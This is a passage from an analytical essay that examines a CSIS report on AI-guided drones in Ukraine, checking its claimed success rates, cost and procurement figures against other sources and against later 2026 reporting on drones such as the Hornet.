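Long-range drones have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border and then avoid air defences. People plan the route in advance, often with more than 1,000 waypoints. An industry representative told Bondar that some of the more advanced drones work out their position by comparing sensor readings with stored satellite and terrain data, so they can stay on the route without GPS.

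The reconnaissance drones that the American company Skydio supplies to Ukraine could at first navigate by camera only below 30 metres, because too few ground features were clearly visible from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

People still do much of the intelligence work behind a Lyutyi mission. One operator described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages that set out the target and each minute of the flight. The operator hadn't met the analysts who wrote it.

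Bondar's evidence for manual steering on the final approach is weaker than her evidence about FPV drones. She relies largely on this operator, who spoke of approaching targets more than 1,250 kilometres away, often without an "optical channel". Bondar takes this as a sign of manual control, but if the phrase means a live video feed, it is hard to see how someone could steer around obstacles without one. Ukrainian officials wouldn't explain how the drone stays in contact with its operator. Bondar also writes that AI lets some long-range drones find their target on the final approach, so the Lyutyi may not be typical.

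### The Fourth Law's five stages

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, has published a five-stage plan for reaching full autonomy, and Bondar considers the plan representative of how Ukrainian companies approach it. By December 2026 the company had clearly reached two of the stages.

| Stage | What the drone does by itself | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-mile guidance | Flies into a target that the pilot chose | In mass production and combat use |
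| Last-mile bombing | Drops a bomb on a target that the pilot chose | Launched in 2025 |
| Automatic targeting | Finds, identifies and engages targets | Partly developed; pilots still choose targets |
| Navigation without GPS | Finds its way using maps and onboard sensors | Apparently still a goal |
| Take-off and landing | Starts and ends its own flight | Apparently still a goal |

The TFL-1 guidance module is now used well beyond the company's own aircraft. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reported that another manufacturer's FPV drone with TFL-1 had been officially registered. By December, according to Militarnyi, more than 70 military units used the company's autonomy systems, which are also installed in interceptors and bomber drones.

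Automatic bombing was still in laboratory development when Bondar wrote the report. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the operator of the finished product, TFL-2, still chooses the target, but the software calculates when to release the bomb. The drone then climbs away and returns control to the operator, who can bring it home and use it again. TFL-2 automates more of the attack than TFL-1 does.

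That could change at the automatic targeting stage. The company's descriptions of this stage vary. Bondar describes software that identifies and tracks targets, while Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) lists "target detection and engagement". If the drone only points out targets, the pilot still decides whether to attack. If it also attacks them unprompted, it is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, even if a person has to launch it and it needs GPS to navigate. A company could therefore build an autonomous weapon well before it finished the plan.

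The Fourth Law had part of this technology by 2025. It sells a module that detects and tracks Shahed drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, in the feed from a thermal camera. The interceptor's pilot still decides when and from which direction to attack. The developers said they were also working on automating that decision.

Some of the company's forecasts have been too optimistic. It told CSIS that guidance for fixed-wing drones would come soon, but Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported that TFL-1 still could not work on them. In July 2025, Azhnyuk expected individual demonstrations of full autonomy by the end of that year. A company representative was more cautious, telling Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would reduce operators' workload over the next two to three years but not replace them.

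In June 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov still described the "next step" as cheap drones that search for and destroy targets, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. Two months later, Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a reported "Terminator" test in which the machine made the final decision to attack. If the report is accurate, the test went well beyond the AI-assisted targeting that Ukrainian forces were already using.

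## Success rates, numbers fielded and the report's reception

The best-known claim in Bondar's CSIS report is that autonomous navigation raises the share of drone missions that engage their target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Bondar's only stated basis for these figures is that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed they were correct.

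Bondar says the change makes strikes "three to four times" more likely to succeed, which is cautious by her own numbers. A rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is an increase by a factor of between 3.5 and 8, or 5 at the midpoints of the two ranges.

The gain also depends on who is flying. Frontline operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. If guidance raised the skilled pilots' success rate to 70 or 80 percent, that would be an improvement by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7. Most of the benefit would go to average and new pilots. That is valuable to an army short of trained people, but a good drone unit can expect much less than the headline figure.

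### Drones per hit

Bondar also writes that autonomous navigation can often reduce the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the average number of drones per hit is 1/p.

| Type of mission | Success rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV missions | 10–15% | 6.7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
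| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

At a 12 percent success rate, one success takes 8.3 drones on average, and at 75 percent it takes 1.3. These averages are so close to Bondar's drone counts that somebody may have calculated the counts from the percentages. If so, the counts are not additional evidence for the percentages.

The average also understates how unreliable the weaker drones are. If a team sends eight drones that each have a 12 percent chance of hitting, there is a 36 percent chance that all of them miss. Two drones with a 75 percent chance each would both miss about 6 percent of the time, and a team would need 22 of the weaker drones to match that.

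In practice, the attempts are not independent. If fog or a jammer next to an artillery piece defeats the first drone, it will probably defeat the next seven. Guidance could be worth more than the simple formula suggests against a jammed target and less against an undefended one.

### What counts as a success

Bondar doesn't define success. It could mean that the drone reached the target, exploded on it or put it out of action.

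*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) shows how much the success rate depends on how it is defined. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its missions. He found that 43 percent of sorties succeeded, counting only those in which the drone hit the right target and exploded properly. When he included missions that his team had declined because of weather, technical faults or interference, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent.

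The pilots and drones were the same in both calculations, but the first rate is 1.4 to 2.2 times the second. If Bondar's interviewees counted every requested mission for ordinary drones but only actual launches for guided ones, some of the improvement came from the difference in counting methods.

Bondar also does not compare similar pilots attacking similar targets with and without guidance under the same jamming. Better units may have received the guided drones first, or pilots may have saved them for large vehicles in clear weather. The interviewees probably also had little experience with guided drones. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, published on the same day as the CSIS report, noted that reports of AI-guided drones had only begun to reappear the previous autumn.

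Drones lost before the pilot can lock on also limit the overall success rate, which is the share of drones that reach lock-on multiplied by the share of those that then hit. An overall rate of 75 percent therefore requires at least three-quarters of the drones to reach lock-on, and more if the guidance ever fails. According to Breaking Defense, the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Jajcay's operators were often up to 10 kilometres from the target, and at that distance the pilot would still have to get the drone through at least the first 90 percent of the flight.

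Jajcay's statistics allow a rough check of Bondar's range. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's sorties. If guidance had turned all of these into hits, the success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 percent. But in about 10 percent of all sorties, the drone hit the target and its warhead failed to explode. If warheads had failed in the same share of the added hits, the success rate would have been about 68 percent.

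This assumes that every jammed drone was already close enough to lock on, which favors the software. Jajcay's commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jamming was almost certain. But guidance would also have prevented some of the misses that he says were routine even for experienced pilots. A team like his could therefore reach a rate of 70 to 80 percent, but only with very good guidance and few losses on the way.

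Jajcay's figures are more useful than Bondar's for judging performance, because he states what he counted and was not selling a drone. However, he describes one team and doesn't say how many sorties he counted.

He also found that hits often achieved little. The vast majority of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb dropped by a reusable drone, had already struck. Only a single-digit percentage of sorties were precision strikes that only an FPV drone could have carried out. AI guidance would have helped the team hit more of its targets, but it would not have made those targets more worthwhile.

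### Training and cost

Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying once required extensive practice. The comparison is slightly misleading because the short course covers only the guidance function, and a pilot still has to fly an unstable aircraft to the target area and find something to attack. Jajcay puts the standard Ukrainian course for drone pilots at about five weeks and thinks its graduates need more experience. Guidance removes the hardest moments of the flight, so it should shorten training, though probably not to a day for a complete beginner.

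The cost argument is stronger. Jajcay estimates that an FPV sortie uses about $500 of materiel, so at a success rate of 12 percent each hit costs about $4,200. If adding one of The Fourth Law's $100 modules raised the rate to 75 percent, each hit would cost $800.

The saving shrinks if the AI is expensive or the pilots are already good. In UNN's *Ukraine orders first 10 thousand AI drones through Prozorro* (2024), Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, said an FPV drone with AI would cost "a few hundred dollars more", though he expected the difference to fall. With $300 of extra equipment, each hit costs about $1,070 at a 75 percent success rate. Jajcay's team, with a 43 percent success rate, paid about $1,160 per hit, so it would have saved only 8 percent.

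Bondar also expects savings because drones with autonomous navigation can return to base and fly again. This is true of reconnaissance drones and bombers, but an FPV drone that explodes on its target can't be reused. Jajcay also points out that a mortar shell costs less than $100, but he doesn't say how many shells it takes to hit a target, so his figures don't show which weapon is cheaper.

### The 10,000 drones

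Bondar writes that Ukrainian forces began purchasing 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 and that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in total that year. In another chapter, she gives 2 million as the number of drones Ukraine contracted. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones are about 0.5 percent of either total.

The purchase was almost certainly one that Fedorov had announced publicly. Komersant Ukrainian's *Historic tender* (2024) reported on 1 August that Ukraine was inviting bids for domestically made FPV drones with machine vision, the first such tender on the state procurement platform Prozorro. About a month later, UNN reported that a tender for the first 10,000 drones was under way and that more than ten companies had applied.

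Fedorov's description of the drones in Babel's *A tender for the purchase of domestic FPV drones was announced* suggests that the money was for last-mile guidance. In her chapter on target recognition, Bondar presents the purchase as a response to the advantages of that technology, but a drone that follows whatever its pilot points at needs little ability to recognise targets.

The tender, or invitation to bid, was held in a closed part of Prozorro that hides sensitive information. UNN reported no deliveries, and Bondar says only that purchasing had begun. Breaking Defense went further and described 10,000 drones that "definitely used AI guidance", but some of those drones may not have reached the front by the end of 2024.

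Bondar told Breaking Defense, with good reason, that the actual total might be much higher. The Fourth Law told her that dozens of manufacturers had already integrated its modules, and a single central tender would not have covered all of those drones.

Using a different total for 2024 hardly changes the percentage, and the total is much less uncertain than the number of drones with AI. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian Defense Ministry delivers over 1.2 million drones to defenders in 2024*, the Defence Ministry supplied 1.2 million drones that year, so 10,000 with AI would be 0.8 percent of them.

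Breaking Defense also compared the 10,000 with the number of drones that Ukraine uses in an average month "by some estimates". Those estimates don't fit production of nearly 2 million a year. If Ukraine used drones about as fast as it built them in 2024, 10,000 would have lasted less than two days.

### Half of all purchases, and a twelve-fold increase

Bondar estimated in the same interview that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. No published target existed, so the estimate was her reading of the military's intentions.

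Breaking Defense then calculated that if Ukraine fielded a million AI-guided drones, and these hit three to four times as often as ordinary ones, the result would be "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". This doesn't follow. If the fleet stays the same size and half of it becomes three to four times as effective while the other half performs as before, the number of hits rises by a factor of 2 to 2.5. For a twelve-fold rise, Ukraine would also need about five or six times as many drones.

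Even a 2- to 2.5-fold increase in hits does not increase Russian losses by the same factor if many of the drones attack targets that a mortar has already struck, as Jajcay's team did.

### How others used the report

Breaking Defense put the gain in effectiveness in its headline and spent much of the article on how Ukraine trains small models on battlefield data. It also included Bondar's warning that killer robots were still a long way off, a point that Nover's GZERO article stressed.

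The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank that tracks the war closely, made the most substantial later use of Bondar's report in Kateryna Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published on 2 June 2025. Stepanenko concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI and machine learning at scale. Business Insider repeated that conclusion to a wider audience in *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

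Stepanenko's conclusion is compatible with Bondar's report, though it sounds like a rebuttal, because a technology can make each drone that has it much better even when very few drones have it. The conclusion is only partly independent confirmation, since its footnote cites Bondar's 2024 and 2025 reports along with two other articles. The link to the 2025 report leads to her account of the attack near Lyptsi, which contains no figure for how many drones used AI.

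Bondar and Stepanenko differ in tone partly because they define AI differently. Stepanenko uses "AI" mainly for systems that can choose targets and adapt on their own, and treats image recognition and target lock as machine learning. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has selected is therefore "AI-enabled" by Bondar's definition but not fully so by Stepanenko's.

The more serious challenge to Bondar comes from a Ukrainian manufacturer whom Stepanenko cites. After testing machine-vision drones for almost two years, he said in May 2025 that the technology was "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used at the front. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Bondar reported an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and a guidance system that could hit vehicles moving at 80 kilometres an hour.

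Both accounts come from people in the industry, who may have used different cameras and software. But manufacturers have little reason to criticise a technology they are developing, so the complaint deserves more weight than a sales figure. The complaint also suggests that Bondar's 70 to 80 percent described the better products or favourable conditions.

Another manufacturer's complaint is that drones are lost before lock-on. The head of a Ukrainian drone company said in summer 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near the target, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. Guidance over the last few hundred metres does not help if the drone is lost before then. Stepanenko reports that both armies turned to fibre-optic drones instead, and a Ukrainian company commander at the front said the same. Jajcay notes that these cost about twice as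 much as radio-controlled drones of similar range and that the cable can snag.

### AI guidance in 2026

The finding that few drones used AI is now out of date. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (July 2026), the journalist David Axe writes that Ukraine began putting AI guidance on short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025, and on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. He says that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a New York Times report from January, described both armies fielding drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack by themselves.

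The best numbers are for the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026) reported on 2 September that a defence source had told the military publication Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. At more than 100 launches a day, use of this one model had matched the whole 2024 tender. 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026) says that the source is unnamed and that Janes also pointed to Russian reports of mass use.

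The extent of AI control on a Hornet is less certain. Janes describes optical tracking for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". 24 Канал reports that most Hornets follow a pre-programmed route, while operators fly some directly. Following such a route requires no AI, though the software could still take over near the target. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* calls the AI control partial, which fits these accounts better than the claim in The Straits Times that Hornets are fully AI-powered. These accounts therefore do not establish that software chose the target, or even steered the final approach, in all 10,000 launches.

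The evidence that the attacks hurt Russia is better than the evidence for most manufacturers' claims. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian-language military channels have acknowledged systematic losses to Hornets on supply routes. Those channels have no obvious reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, though some may exaggerate the losses to demand better defences. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, judged that protecting roads far behind the front with nets or constant patrols would be extremely costly and slow for Russia.

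AI explains only part of this success. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres, according to Janes, and costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana. Ukraine is also attacking more often, and President Zelenskyy said in May that the number of strikes more than 20 kilometres away had quadrupled. Large numbers of cheap drones would have caused Russia trouble on poorly defended roads even with simpler guidance.

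Some of the sceptics' observations have held up better than the conclusion that AI drones were rare. The manufacturer who called the technology raw also said that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, and the Hornet is one of these. Jajcay advised NATO armies to buy something more sophisticated and more resistant to jamming than an FPV drone for the few precision strikes they need. The Hornet is closer to what he recommended than to the $500 drones he flew. He also complained about dud warheads, bad weather and the quarter of drones that had faults before take-off, none of which better guidance can fix.

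It is unclear whether half of the drones Ukraine bought in 2025 had AI guidance, as Bondar expected. Axe's account supports the direction of her forecast, but his production figures of millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year include drones without AI. Ukrainian forces have now flown far more guided drones than they had when Bondar's interviewees agreed on the 70 to 80 percent success rate, but Ukraine appears not to have published mission data that would confirm or refute it.
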